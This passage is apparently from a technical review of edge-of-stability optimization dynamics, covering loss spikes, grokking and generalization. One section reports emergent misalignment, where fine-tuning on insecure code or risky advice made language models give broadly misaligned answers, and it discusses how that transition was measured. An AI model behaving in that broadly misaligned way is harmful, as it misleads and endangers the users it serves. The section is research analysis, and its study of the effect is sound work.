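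Spikes later in training can come from Adam itself. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces some of them to periods when squared gradients become much smaller than Adam's running average of them. The average then decays by a factor of β₂ per step, so the effective step sizes grow even if the loss surface does not change. At β₂ = 0.95, the value in most of Cai and colleagues' runs, the preconditioned sharpness would rise by about 2.6% per step, or 29% in ten steps. It can therefore pass the threshold without progressive sharpening.

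Minibatch noise probably makes the spikes of self-stabilization smaller. In the noise-free cycle, the largest spikes follow periods when the oscillation has almost died out and the sharpness overshoots. Noise keeps the oscillation from becoming that small. When Liao and colleagues simulated their map, stronger noise broke up the regular cycles and reduced the swings in x² without changing its mean.

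Not every spike is a sign of the threshold, though. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman and colleagues (2023) studied failures caused by growing scores inside the attention layers and by drift in the output scores, and reproduced both in small models by raising the learning rate. Normalizing the vectors used to compute attention scores fixed the first, and adding a regularization term to the loss fixed the second. Cai and colleagues used the same normalization, so their stable runs are a poor guide to networks without it.

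### Where the measures and the studies disagree

Each study measures a different stand-in for stability.

| Measure | What it uses | Value at the edge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | Largest eigenvalue of the full-loss Hessian | 2/η for full-batch gradient descent | Settles lower with small minibatches |
| Batch sharpness | Curvature of each minibatch's loss along its own gradient | 2/η for SGD | Differs from sharpness even with a full batch |
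| Critical sharpness | Loss along the next update | 2/η for gradient descent, higher for AdamW | Rises when the gradient changes direction |
| Ratio q | Simulated steps on a quadratic model | 1 | Fixed rescaling matrix and added curvature |
| Muon's effective curvature | Expected loss change over a step | 2ρ/η | Near balance whenever the loss changes slowly |

The results differ most clearly for small minibatches. In Andreyev and Beneventano's account, SGD is at a stability threshold when measured by batch sharpness, and only the full-batch sharpness is lower. In Cai and colleagues' AdamW runs, the optimizer's stability threshold moved away from the learning rate used in training, so below a certain minibatch size training was not at the edge of stability. The optimizers differ, and Cai and colleagues also lowered the learning rate along with the minibatch size, which raises the sharpness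 at which training becomes unstable and slows sharpening. Measuring batch sharpness and q on the same runs would show whether the two findings conflict.

The studies also differ on what happens when the learning rate decays. Kalra and colleagues found that preconditioned sharpness rises with the threshold, while Cai and colleagues found that training often drops below the rising threshold and sometimes never reaches it again. The difference may depend on how far and how fast the learning rate falls, since Cai and colleagues saw training return to the edge after milder cuts from high rates.

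The evidence suggests that the threshold is not a good target when choosing a learning rate. Roulet and colleagues (2024) set the rate at each step to 2 divided by the curvature along the update. Kalra and colleagues report that this can beat a constant rate but not a schedule of warm-up followed by decay. In the Muon experiments, a rate that was temporarily too high gave the best final loss, and the largest AdamW model trained best at a rate where most simulations diverged.

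## Effects of the instability on what a network learns

Two networks with the same training loss can respond differently to new inputs. Large learning rates often produce networks that do better on new data, and one proposed reason is that the oscillation at the edge of stability changes which function training finds. Researchers have mostly tested this by varying the learning rate, but a larger learning rate also has other effects, so these experiments rarely isolate the effect of the oscillation.

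### Threshold neurons

In one small model, the stability threshold decides whether the network learns a useful feature at all. Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, trained networks to find a signal in noise. Each example is a list of d numbers. All of them contain random noise, and one randomly chosen entry also contains a signal of size 3, either positive or negative. The label is the sign of the signal. The network has three parameters:

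f(x) = a₊ Σᵢ ReLU(xᵢ + b) + a₋ Σᵢ ReLU(−xᵢ + b)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A good solution has positive a₊, negative a₋ and a negative bias b. If b = −1, an entry affects the output only when its absolute value exceeds 1. This removes about two thirds of the pure noise entries and usually keeps the signal. Ahn and colleagues call a ReLU unit with a negative bias a threshold neuron.

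The experiments used full-batch gradient descent from b = 0, with d = 200 and 300 examples. Every run lasted until η times the number of steps reached 10, so that all learning rates covered the same gradient-flow time. At η = 0.000025 and 0.00025, the bias b barely moved. At η = 0.0025 it fell noticeably, while the loss rose and fell and the sum a₊ + a₋ swung widely. Test accuracy also increased with the learning rate. A finer sweep of learning rates showed an abrupt change near η = 0.0006.

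The explanation starts from the early phase of training, when the output is almost the same for every example because the sum over 200 noisy entries stays close to its average. Let A = d(a₊ + a₋), and let g(b) be the average of ReLU(z + b) over standard normal noise z. The output is then about s = A·g(b). Half the labels are positive and half negative, so the average loss is

ℓ(s) = ½ ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) + ½ ln(1 + eˢ)

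This is lowest at s = 0, where A = 0. Gradient descent gives

A → A − 2ηd²ℓ′(s)g(b)

b → b − ηℓ′(s)A·g′(b)

Near A = 0, the first line multiplies A by 1 − ½ηd²g(b)², so the sharpness is ½d²g(b)². At b = 0 this equals d²/(4π), or about 3,183 for d = 200. It exceeds 2/η when η > 8π/d², or about 0.00063 for the same d.

Above that rate, A oscillates. The slope ℓ′(s) always has the same sign as A, so ℓ′(s)A is positive whether A is positive or negative, and every swing lowers b. As b falls, g(b) and the sharpness fall too, until the sharpness drops below 2/η and the oscillation dies out. This process is self-stabilization. In this model, the sharpness at the bottom of the valley depends only on the bias, so the network can become stable only by forming a threshold neuron.

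Ahn and colleagues prove that when the step size η is below 8π/d², the final bias is zero up to a term of order 1/d². Above that threshold, the final bias is negative and does not shrink toward zero as d grows. At η = 10π/d², for example, it is below −0.087. The same formula gives about −0.49 or lower for the run at η = 0.0025. In this model, gradient flow keeps the bias close to zero however long it runs.

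The proof covers these simplified equations, which track the three-parameter network during early training. That network is given the directions that can contain the signal. Ahn and colleagues saw falling biases and an uneven loss in a larger network that had to learn the directions, and in a ResNet-18 on two classes of CIFAR-10, but the result is still unproved for such networks. The equations for A and b contain no signal, so the push towards a negative bias comes from the noise and the evenly split labels. It improves accuracy here because thresholds suit the task.

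### Examples that pull in opposite directions

The oscillation in that model arises because positive and negative examples need opposite outputs from the same feature. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) found groups of examples with this property in ordinary training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and recorded the loss on every training image. At a given step, they selected the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most and sorted them into groups by eye.

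The groups of images come in pairs that share a prominent feature but have different labels. One pair is planes and other objects against a bright blue sky, and another is cars and trucks with visible wheels and headlights. In each pair, a change to the weights that lowers one group's loss raises the other's by a similar amount. Both groups have much larger gradients than random images, and much more curvature along the top eigenvector of the full Hessian.

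Early in training, the network learns to assign sky images a probability of "plane" close to the share of planes among them. As the sharpness rises, gradient descent begins to overshoot this value, so one step raises the probability of "plane" for every image with sky and the next lowers it. The losses on sky images with planes and sky images without them then swing in opposite directions with growing amplitude. The overall loss hardly changes at first, because both groups are small, but eventually it spikes. Rosenfeld and Risteski checked these predictions by showing the network a plain sky-colored square throughout training. The probabilities it assigned to the square alternated between "plane" and other classes, as expected.

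A simplified version of the sky example has the same loss as the threshold-neuron model. Let s be the strength of the network's response to sky and u the weight that converts it into a score for "plane". If half the sky images are planes, their average loss is ℓ(us), where ℓ is the function above. A swing of u in either direction therefore lowers s. At a score of 2, the loss is 0.13 on planes and 2.13 on the other sky images, and the gradient from the other images is about seven times as large. The images whose loss a swing raises therefore dominate the next update, and the network comes to rely less on the feature.

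Rosenfeld and Risteski tested for this weakening with a VGG-11 network. They compared a learning rate of 0.1 with a much smaller one that approximates gradient flow (0.0005 in their text, 0.005 in some captions) and measured the size of the network's internal response to blocks of a single color. The two runs matched until the run with the larger rate reached the edge of stability. After that, the response gradually shrank at the larger rate and kept growing at the smaller one.

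This comparison supports the claim that large steps limit a network's use of easily learned features such as background color. Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that this effect may explain why networks trained by gradient flow generalize poorly, but a weaker response to a color does not necessarily mean better accuracy on new images. They also note that some methods that reduce oscillation improve generalization.

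Rosenfeld and Risteski's conjecture that opposing groups cause the edge of stability has weaker support. It relies on swings in these groups' losses coinciding closely with spikes in the overall loss, which does not show that training would stay stable without the groups. At the bottom of any valley, the gradients of individual examples along the steep direction must cancel, so some examples always pull each way. Rosenfeld and Risteski found opposing groups even when a small network fitted evenly spaced points on a polynomial curve, which have no outliers in the usual sense. The groups in natural images are distinctive because they are small, have very large gradients and share features people can recognize. GPT-2 showed a similar pattern on web text, for instance in sequences that end in a colon, where the next token may be a line break or the word "the".

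A two-layer linear model offers a partial explanation of why the sharpness rises. In the model, a rare, large feature appears with both signs and is useless to the network, so the best weight on it is zero. The curvature along that weight is αc², where c is the output layer's weight and α measures the size of the rare feature. Learning the ordinary signal requires a larger c, which increases this curvature even though the network does not use the rare feature. Gradient flow in this model provably lowers the sharpness at first and then raises it.

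### Which examples gain from staying at the edge

These results leave open whether the oscillation helps some examples at the expense of others. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more direct intervention in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units to separate cars from trucks, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, full-batch gradient descent and η = 0.01. When the sharpness first reached the threshold of 200, they split the run in two. They kept the learning rate the same in one branch, which stayed at the edge, and halved it in the other, which raised the threshold to 400 and made training stable until the sharpness reached that value.

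The training set contained four groups of 50 images that Kwag and colleagues had selected or constructed in advance. The table shows the branch in which each group's loss fell faster, over five random seeds with squared-error loss.

| Group | Images | Faster branch |
|---|---|---|
| Inliers | Close to the average image of their class | Halved rate |
| Boundary points | Nearest neighbors split about evenly between the classes | Halved rate |
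| Input-outliers | Shifted far away from the other class's average | Edge of stability |
| Output-outliers | Typical images with the wrong label | Edge of stability |

Staying at the edge therefore redistributed learning among the groups. Kwag and colleagues attribute the advantage to the group's gradient, which must point along the top eigenvector of the Hessian and remain large during training.

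Kwag and colleagues tested each condition separately. To test the first, they shifted each input-outlier in a random direction, instead of shifting all those in a class in the same direction, and kept the distance the same. The gradient of the input-outliers no longer lined up with the top eigenvector, and most of the group's advantage disappeared. To test the second, they switched to cross-entropy loss, under which the gradient of a confidently classified example shrinks almost to zero. The input-outliers' gradient still pointed along the eigenvector but became too small to matter, and only the mislabeled images benefited from training at the edge of stability.

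Natural images showed a weaker version of the pattern. Before training reached the edge, an image's distance from its class average had almost no relation to how well its gradient lined up with the top eigenvector (rank correlation −0.11). At the edge, the correlation was 0.39. This part of the evidence is observational, and the relation reversed later in training.

The theory behind the experiment extends the work of Damian and colleagues. At the edge of stability, the average path has an extra drift in the direction that lowers the sharpness, and a group benefits if this drift also lowers its loss. Whether a group benefits therefore depends on how its loss changes along the gradient of the sharpness, which the simplest version of the theory takes to be perpendicular to the top eigenvector. Alignment with the eigenvector is only a proxy for alignment with this gradient, so the controlled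 comparisons are stronger evidence than the proposed mechanism.

Halving the learning rate also halves the distance that training covers per step. Kwag and colleagues plot the losses against η times the number of steps, which removes this difference to a first approximation, although they also describe comparing the branches step for step. The difference in distance alone would normally make the loss fall faster at the higher rate for every group whose gradient agrees with the overall gradient, so it would not explain why the network learned typical images faster after the cut.

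The trade-off also held for two other architectures, for minibatch training and for momentum, though the group that gained most sometimes changed. The trade-off weakened with more classes. On small ImageNet images, training at the edge of stability helped the input-outliers when there were two or three classes, but every group did better at the halved learning rate when there were five or ten. Kwag and colleagues suggest that with more classes several sharp directions compete, so no single eigenvector determines the outcome.

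Their results on test images are preliminary, since each comes from one random seed. For cats and dogs, they measured accuracy on 50 ambiguous test images after adding tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. The branch at the edge did better when boundary points dominated the top eigenvector. The branch with the halved learning rate did better when they moved the input-outliers further away, which made the outliers dominate instead. The kind of robustness that improves may therefore depend on the composition of the training data.

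### What a language model forgets in fine-tuning

Developers usually pretrain a language model on large amounts of text and then fine-tune it on examples of the behavior they want, such as following instructions. Fine-tuning can damage the model's existing abilities. In 2025, Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining can make this damage worse, so that a model performs worse after fine-tuning even if it performed better before. They called this catastrophic overtraining.

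In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters on conversations with an assistant, at a range of constant learning rates. Average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and reasoning fell for every model. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained at higher rates had lost more accuracy, and their internal activations had rotated further from those of the original model. Only the learning rate differed between these runs, so it caused the difference.

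During the first 100 steps, the activations rotated roughly in proportion to the step size, but the loss fell less per unit of step size as the step grew. The descent lemma's formula for the loss decrease, η(1 − ηλ/2)‖∇L‖², is exact on a quadratic if λ is the curvature along the step. The step moves the weights by η‖∇L‖, so if the rotation is proportional to the distance moved, the rotation per unit of loss reduction is proportional to 1/(1 − ηλ/2) for a given gradient norm. This factor rises from 1.1 at ηλ = 0.2 to 2 at ηλ = 1 and 10 at ηλ = 1.8, so higher learning rates change the model more for the same loss reduction.

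Since the factor depends only on the product ηλ, starting from a sharper model should act like raising the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues found this when they fixed the fine-tuning learning rate and started from different pretraining checkpoints. Later checkpoints were sharper, and their activations rotated faster as the step size grew. Later checkpoints also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of sharpness.

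They could not compute the sharpness, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, for models with billions of parameters, so they estimated it indirectly. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to all the weights and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the predicted probabilities of the next token changed. On checkpoints of a 14-million-parameter model, this estimate closely followed the true sharpness. It could follow it less closely in larger models, because for small noise the expected change is proportional to a sum of curvatures over all directions rather than to the largest one.

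By this estimate, sharpness rose during the pretraining of five language models. Two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, trained at a constant learning rate for a long time before the rate decayed. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat until the decay and then rose steeply, as expected if the learning rate limits the curvature. In SmolLM3, the loss of accuracy from fine-tuning also increased abruptly when the decay began. This timing makes the total amount of pretraining a less likely explanation for the increase, but the evidence is still correlational.

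The proposed explanation is that decaying the learning rate during pretraining raises sharpness, which in turn increases forgetting. Rofin and colleagues tried to confirm the first step directly but failed. They continued pretraining SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate decaying to zero over the second half. The estimated sharpness was similar in both runs and even fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that the different training text affected the result. They also cite concurrent work by Watts and colleagues, who reduced forgetting by controlling sharpness during pretraining. The effect of the fine-tuning rate on forgetting is well established, but it remains unconfirmed that decay raises sharpness, and none of these measurements shows that the models were at the edge of stability.

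### Does the edge of stability improve generalization?

The belief that the instability improves generalization combines the claim that large learning rates keep the sharpness low with the claim that flatter solutions generalize better. Several findings support the second claim. Training methods designed to find flat regions often improve accuracy on new data, and studies that Rofin and colleagues cite found that sharper language models performed worse after fine-tuning.

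Sharpness alone cannot determine how well a network generalizes. For the loss ½(xy − 1)², the weights x = y = 1 and the weights x = 4, y = ¼ give the same product and therefore the same output for every input, but the sharpness is 2 at the first and about 16 at the second. In real networks, researchers have also found flat solutions that generalize poorly and sharp ones that generalize well.

In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add evidence against sharpness as a predictor of generalization. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on a small collection of Wikipedia articles with many combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. With AdamW, sharper models had smaller gaps between training and test loss, the opposite of the usual expectation.

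Under minibatch training, the weights keep moving within some region instead of settling at a point. Tuci and colleagues propose a measure, the sharpness dimension, that uses all the Hessian eigenvalues λᵢ. For each eigenvalue, they take the logarithm of the multiplier's size, |1 − ηλᵢ|, find its largest value over the region and average over minibatches. A positive result means growth. With the results sorted in decreasing order, the sharpness dimension is the number of terms that can be added before the total turns negative, plus a fraction for the next term.

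If the sorted numbers are 0.2, −0.05, −0.1 and −0.3, the running totals are 0.2, 0.15, 0.05 and −0.25, so the dimension is 3 + 0.05/0.3, or about 3.17. If 0.2 is instead followed by at least 200 values of −0.001, the dimension is 201. Nearly flat directions contribute values close to zero, so in a large network they largely determine the dimension. The largest eigenvalue, which defines the edge of stability, may contribute little.

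Tuci and colleagues prove an upper bound on the generalization gap, the difference between the loss on new data and on the training data, that holds for every point in the region. The main term is

4B√(D ln(1/δ)/n)

where B is the largest possible loss, D the sharpness dimension, n the number of training examples and δ a small number that sets the resolution. This term is below B only if D is less than n/(16 ln(1/δ)). With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, D would have to be below about 800, which a network with many flat directions can easily exceed. The theorem also assumes a bounded loss and a smooth update rule, which rules out standard cross-entropy and ReLU networks, and the bound includes a term for how strongly the region depends on the training data.

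The theory explains how a network could generalize in spite of the instability, because the weights may explore a region of much lower dimension than the full weight space. The theorem does not show that reaching the edge of stability helps. The dimension rises from zero when every direction contracts to at least 1 once one direction expands, which makes the bound looser.

The experiments compare how well different measures rank training runs by their generalization gap. In a network with 12,960 weights trained on handwritten digits at 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, the sharpness dimension ranked the runs best. A measure based only on the most expanding direction had a weak negative correlation with the gap. In a larger network on the same task, the dimension again ranked the runs best overall, but an older measure based on the path of the weights did slightly better when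 only one setting varied at a time. For GPT-2, smoothed estimates of the dimension had the most consistent positive correlations across three optimizers.

These results are all correlations. The learning rate and batch size affect the sharpness dimension, but they can also affect the generalization gap in other ways, and Tuci and colleagues did not vary the dimension while holding the learning rate and batch size fixed.

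## Optimizer instability compared with sudden changes in behavior

Researchers sometimes see a model's behavior, meaning the outputs it gives to different inputs, change abruptly during training. Such a change is different from crossing the stability threshold 2/η, though the two look similar, because the threshold applies to the weights, and weights on opposite sides of it can produce the same outputs. In the earlier product-loss example, two weight settings with the same output had sharpness 2 and about 16. At η = 0.2 the threshold is 10, so gradient descent is stable only at the setting with sharpness 2.

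Linking an abrupt change in behavior to the optimizer requires separate evidence. Researchers have followed training closely around such changes in two cases, grokking and emergent misalignment.

### Grokking and slingshots

Grokking is a jump in accuracy on new examples long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues discovered it in small networks learning arithmetic. In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), Thilak, Littwin and colleagues studied it in a two-layer Transformer with about 450,000 weights that learned division modulo 97. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but validation accuracy began to rise only after about 100,000 steps.

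During the wait, training went through repeated cycles in which the size (norm) of the last layer's weights grew rapidly, the training loss spiked, and the norm then levelled off. Thilak and colleagues call this cycle a slingshot. The network's internal features hardly changed while the norm grew but changed quickly at the spike, when validation accuracy typically rose too. The table shows what happened when they altered the training run.

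| Training run | Slingshots | Generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Adam with ε = 10⁻⁸ | Yes | Late and sudden |
| Adam with ε = 10⁻⁵ | No | None after 500,000 steps |
| SGD with momentum, three learning rates | No | None after 1.5 million steps |
| Adam with strong weight decay | No | Fast |
| Adam with last-layer weights and features rescaled to length one | None at a well-chosen scale | Late |

The first two rows support a link, because changing the constant ε alone removed both the slingshots and grokking. The SGD runs are weaker evidence. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that grokking under cross-entropy and gradient descent without weight decay takes about 10¹⁰⁰ steps, so 1.5 million would not be enough with or without slingshots. In the last two rows, the network generalized without slingshots.

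Thilak and colleagues explain the role of ε using a simplified Adam that divides each gradient g by |g| + ε. When gradients are much smaller than ε, the step size is effectively η/ε, and the optimizer is guaranteed to converge on a quadratic loss only if the curvature is below 2ε/η. At η = 0.001, this limit is 0.00002 for ε = 10⁻⁸ and 0.02 for ε = 10⁻⁵. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient and the curvature from a confidently classified example both shrink roughly in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Dividing the curvature by |g| + ε cancels this shrinkage until |g| falls below ε, after which the rescaled curvature starts to fall. A larger ε makes this happen earlier, which keeps training stable.

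They also measured curvature along the optimizer's update on four arithmetic tasks, and it peaked near each switch from norm growth to plateau. But Adam's stability depends on curvature after rescaling, and they did not compare the measured values with a threshold. They acknowledge having no satisfactory theory of slingshots. Tuci and colleagues later applied their own sharpness measures to grokking, but a quantity that changes when test accuracy jumps need not cause the jump.

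### Rounding errors as the trigger

Liu and colleagues trace the slingshots to computer arithmetic. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a small number to one more than about 10⁷ times larger leaves the larger number unchanged. Once the correct class's logit exceeds every other by about 16, rounding makes its computed probability exactly 1 and the gradient for that class exactly zero. The gradients for the wrong classes remain small but positive.

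In exact arithmetic, the gradients across all classes add up to zero, because the probabilities and the target values both sum to one. Rounding breaks this balance and starts a feedback loop:

1. Each step pushes the average of the last layer's weights away from the average feature vector.
2. The shifted weights push the features in the opposite direction, and both averages grow exponentially.
3. The growth eventually reduces some example's logit margin below 16, and the gradient for its correct class returns.
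4. Adam's running average of squared gradients has meanwhile decayed almost to nothing, so the next step is very large.

The update at a spike was typically about 50 times as large as in the previous epoch, and the loss returned to the level of random guessing. The spikes disappeared when Liu and colleagues switched to 64-bit arithmetic, even when they used it only for the loss calculation. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) also removes the spikes by using a version of the loss whose gradient does not round to zero.

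These experiments weaken the comparison with the edge of stability. The oversized step is an optimizer instability, but sharpening of the exact loss did not cause it, since the same optimizer at the same learning rate produces no spikes when the arithmetic is precise enough. The spikes may still matter for learning. In Liu and colleagues' runs on modular division, each spike came with a step up in test accuracy. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, spikes appeared to help or hurt generalization depending on how the training controlled the size of the weights.

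### Grokking without instability

Weight decay can produce grokking without slingshots. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) found slingshots in two-layer Transformers, but many one-layer models grokked without them. Reducing the precision of the loss calculation induced slingshots in a one-layer model, which fits the later explanation that rounding errors cause them. One speculation in the paper is that slingshots substitute for regularization when there is no weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto and Barsbey, 2025) found that rounding errors can also prevent grokking by stopping learning. With a softmax designed to avoid these errors, networks grokked without any regularization.

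Some theories do not need finite steps. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) analyzes gradient flow with a small weight decay γ. The weights first move quickly to a manifold where the training loss is stationary. After a time of order 1/γ, they slowly drift along the manifold towards smaller weights, which can suddenly improve performance on new data.

A linear model with two weights can show the same delay. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the correct label is x₁, which is 1 or −1. In the training data x₂ is always zero, while in the test data it is 1 or −1 at random. With weight decay, the training objective is

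½(w₁ − 1)² + ½γ(w₁² + w₂²)

In an example with γ = 0.01, the weights start at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 5. Under gradient flow, w₁ gets close to 0.99 within five units of time, so the model fits the training data. Meanwhile w₂ shrinks slowly, as 5e^(−0.01t). As long as w₂ exceeds w₁, the irrelevant input x₂ determines the sign of the output, and the model classifies half the test examples correctly. At t ≈ 162, w₂ falls below w₁ and test accuracy jumps from 50% to 100%. The curvatures stay at 1.01 and 0.01 throughout. Under gradient descent with η = 0.1, the same jump occurs after about 1,620 steps, and both curvatures are far below the instability threshold of 20.

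The accuracy, which counts correct signs, jumps even though the underlying weight shrinks smoothly. Farid notes a similar pattern in real grokking, where measures of the network's internal circuits improve steadily before test accuracy jumps.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose a different cause. Their network first fits the data with its initial features, almost as a linear model would, and only later learns better ones. Generalization is delayed when the initial features suit the task badly and the dataset is large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together. This account does not involve an optimizer instability either. The evidence therefore suggests that slingshots can lead to grokking, mainly when weight decay is absent, but are not required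 for it.

### The transition in emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also became broadly misaligned on unrelated questions, while matched controls did not. This effect is called emergent misalignment. That year, Turner and colleagues reproduced it in a smaller setting and reported a sharp transition, and Arnold and Lörch also reported a phase transition.

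Turner and colleagues used a rank-1 adapter, which modifies a weight matrix with the product of two trainable vectors while the original weights stay fixed. They associated the transition with a spike in the gradient norm and a rotation of the adapter's vectors. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce these signals in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available language model, on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At every 25th saved checkpoint, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. Another language model scored the answers, and those below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence counted as misaligned.

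The fine-tuned model became misaligned, but the internal signals did not reliably accompany the change. The gradient norm had one clear spike, near step 200, which Rao and colleagues consider spurious. The adapter's vectors also changed direction near step 200, but this did not match the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in later phases. The comparison is imprecise because the rotation curves appear to come from the rank-1 adapter and the misaligned-answer rates from a larger one.

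To measure rotation, Rao and colleagues followed Turner and colleagues in computing the cosine between the displacements from the current vector to the vectors five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine is −1 on a straight path and +1 if the path reverses exactly. A sustained period-two oscillation would also give +1, because five is odd, and independent random steps would give values around zero. A spike in the cosine could therefore reflect a lasting change of direction, an oscillation or more noise.

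None of these quantities is sharpness. An oscillation of size x along a direction of curvature λ adds λx to the gradient, so an instability could raise the gradient norm, but so could a steep stretch of the loss surface. Showing a link to the edge of stability would require measuring the sharpness of the loss with respect to the adapter's weights in the same run and comparing it with the optimizer's threshold. Rao and colleagues did not measure this sharpness.

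Measuring behavior adds uncertainty. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which rescoring the same outputs with different judges or thresholds substantially changed the misalignment rate. Misalignment also varies across prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict alignment scores after fine-tuning from the activations that the evaluation prompts produced before it, so the variation across prompts depends partly on the model before the optimizer's first fine-tuning step.

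### Repeating the run with smaller steps

A direct way to separate the two phenomena is to repeat a run at a learning rate so small that training follows gradient flow:

1. Measure the sharpness throughout the original run and along the small-step run, and keep the new learning rate well below the stability limit.
2. Increase the number of steps in proportion to 1/η, so that both runs cover the same amount of gradient-flow time.
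3. Plot the behavior against η times the number of steps.

If the jump occurs at about the same time on this scale, the instability did not cause it. If the jump disappears or moves, the finite step size affects it. In the threshold-neuron model of Ahn and colleagues, the useful feature appears only above a theoretically predicted learning rate, so in that model the instability does change what the network learns.

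The closest published test of grokking is in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023). Drastically reducing the learning rate η made the loss spikes less visible, and the model still generalized, but after more steps. Limiting the size of the gradient also slowed generalization without preventing it. This suggests that grokking does not depend on large spikes. But training may still have been unstable when the spikes were less visible, and someone would need to check whether the number of steps grew in proportion to 1/η.

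With Adam, a small learning rate does not guarantee that training follows gradient flow. Lowering η from 0.001 to 0.00001 at ε = 10⁻⁸ raises the limit 2ε/η only from 0.00002 to 0.002. Adam's running averages also span a fixed number of steps, so at a smaller learning rate they cover a shorter part of the training path. A clean test would use plain gradient descent or measure the preconditioned sharpness throughout training.

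There appears to be no published gradient-flow test of emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task to find better-aligned solutions. They found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This is weak evidence against a particular schedule causing the misalignment, but it does not show whether the transition would still be sudden with tiny steps. Rao and colleagues used minibatches of two examples, which would complicate the test because sampling noise would remain even if the sharpness were low.

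Gradient flow can itself produce a sudden change. With the product loss ½(xy − 1)², start at x = y = 0.001. The weights stay equal, and their product u = xy follows

du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

The product begins at 10⁻⁶ and takes 5.8 units of time to reach 0.1, then only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. The plateau occurs because training starts near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss curves downwards in some direction. The curvature in that direction is −1, so gradient descent has a multiplier of 1 + η along it. The weights therefore leave the saddle at any learning rate, and a smaller rate only means more steps. The flip at the edge of stability instead requires a multiplier of −1, which gradient descent reaches only when η is large enough.

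Farid describes related cases. Deep linear networks learn one component of the task after another, with plateaus between them. In recurrent networks, researchers have traced abrupt learning to the "ghost" of a saddle-node bifurcation, a region where training slows down because two fixed points have recently merged and vanished. Such a jump would persist in the small-step test and would still be a bifurcation, but of gradient flow rather than the optimizer. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) studied abrupt learning in Transformers and linked the plateau to slow learning of the attention map, which determines how much each position draws on the others. It is not yet known why the map is slow to learn on algorithmic tasks.

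Fluctuations before a jump could provide another test. Farid lists as an open problem whether grokking and similar changes show early warning signs, such as rising variance and autocorrelation. If each step multiplies a small deviation by m and adds random noise with variance V, the variance of the deviation settles at V/(1 − m²), and the correlation between successive deviations is m. The variance rises from about 5V at |m| = 0.9 to 50V at |m| = 0.99 for either sign of m. The correlation approaches −1 before a flip and +1 before a saddle-node bifurcation, so its sign would distinguish them.

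### Changes after training

The edge of stability cannot occur after training, because the weights are no longer updated, but a model's behavior can still change abruptly. A language model's sampling temperature T controls how often it chooses less likely tokens, and Farid found that how often GPT-2's texts end in a repeating loop depends sharply on T. At T = 0.3, 68% of generated texts ended in a loop, compared with 27% at T = 0.5, at most 6% at T = 0.7 and none at T = 0.9 or above.

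The loops can be explained quantitatively without the Hessian. At low temperatures, the chance of leaving a loop during one repetition is roughly e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the smallest gap between the logit of the token that continues the loop and the logit of its nearest competitor. The median gap in GPT-2 by the sixth repetition is 2.33, which gives a chance of about 0.04% at T = 0.3 and 3.6% at T = 0.7. The actual chance is larger at higher temperatures because several competing tokens contribute.

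The critical temperature, however, depends on the length of the text as well as on the model. The median temperature at which a loop has an even chance of surviving falls from 0.67 for one repetition to 0.40 for 1,024. By contrast, the edge-of-stability threshold, 2/η, depends only on the learning rate η.

### Point-by-point comparison

| | Edge of stability | Grokking | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
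| What varies | Weights, from step to step | Accuracy on new examples, over training time | Answers across prompts, over training time |
| What sets the onset | 2/η, or the optimizer's counterpart | No general formula for trained networks | No threshold derived |
| Return to a boundary | Sharpness returns to 2/η | No known mechanism | No known mechanism |
| Effect of a smaller learning rate | Raises the threshold and stops the oscillation until sharpness catches up | Delays generalization in the nearest test | No gradient-flow test |
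| With frozen weights | Cannot occur | Learned ability remains | Harmful answers remain |

The phenomena differ especially in how they reverse. At the edge of stability, a network with too much curvature oscillates, and the oscillation lowers the curvature again. In slingshots, the loss and the size of the weights also cycle, but the accuracy gained at earlier spikes typically remains. Lowering the learning rate after a network has grokked does not restore its old errors, because a smaller step does not move the weights back.

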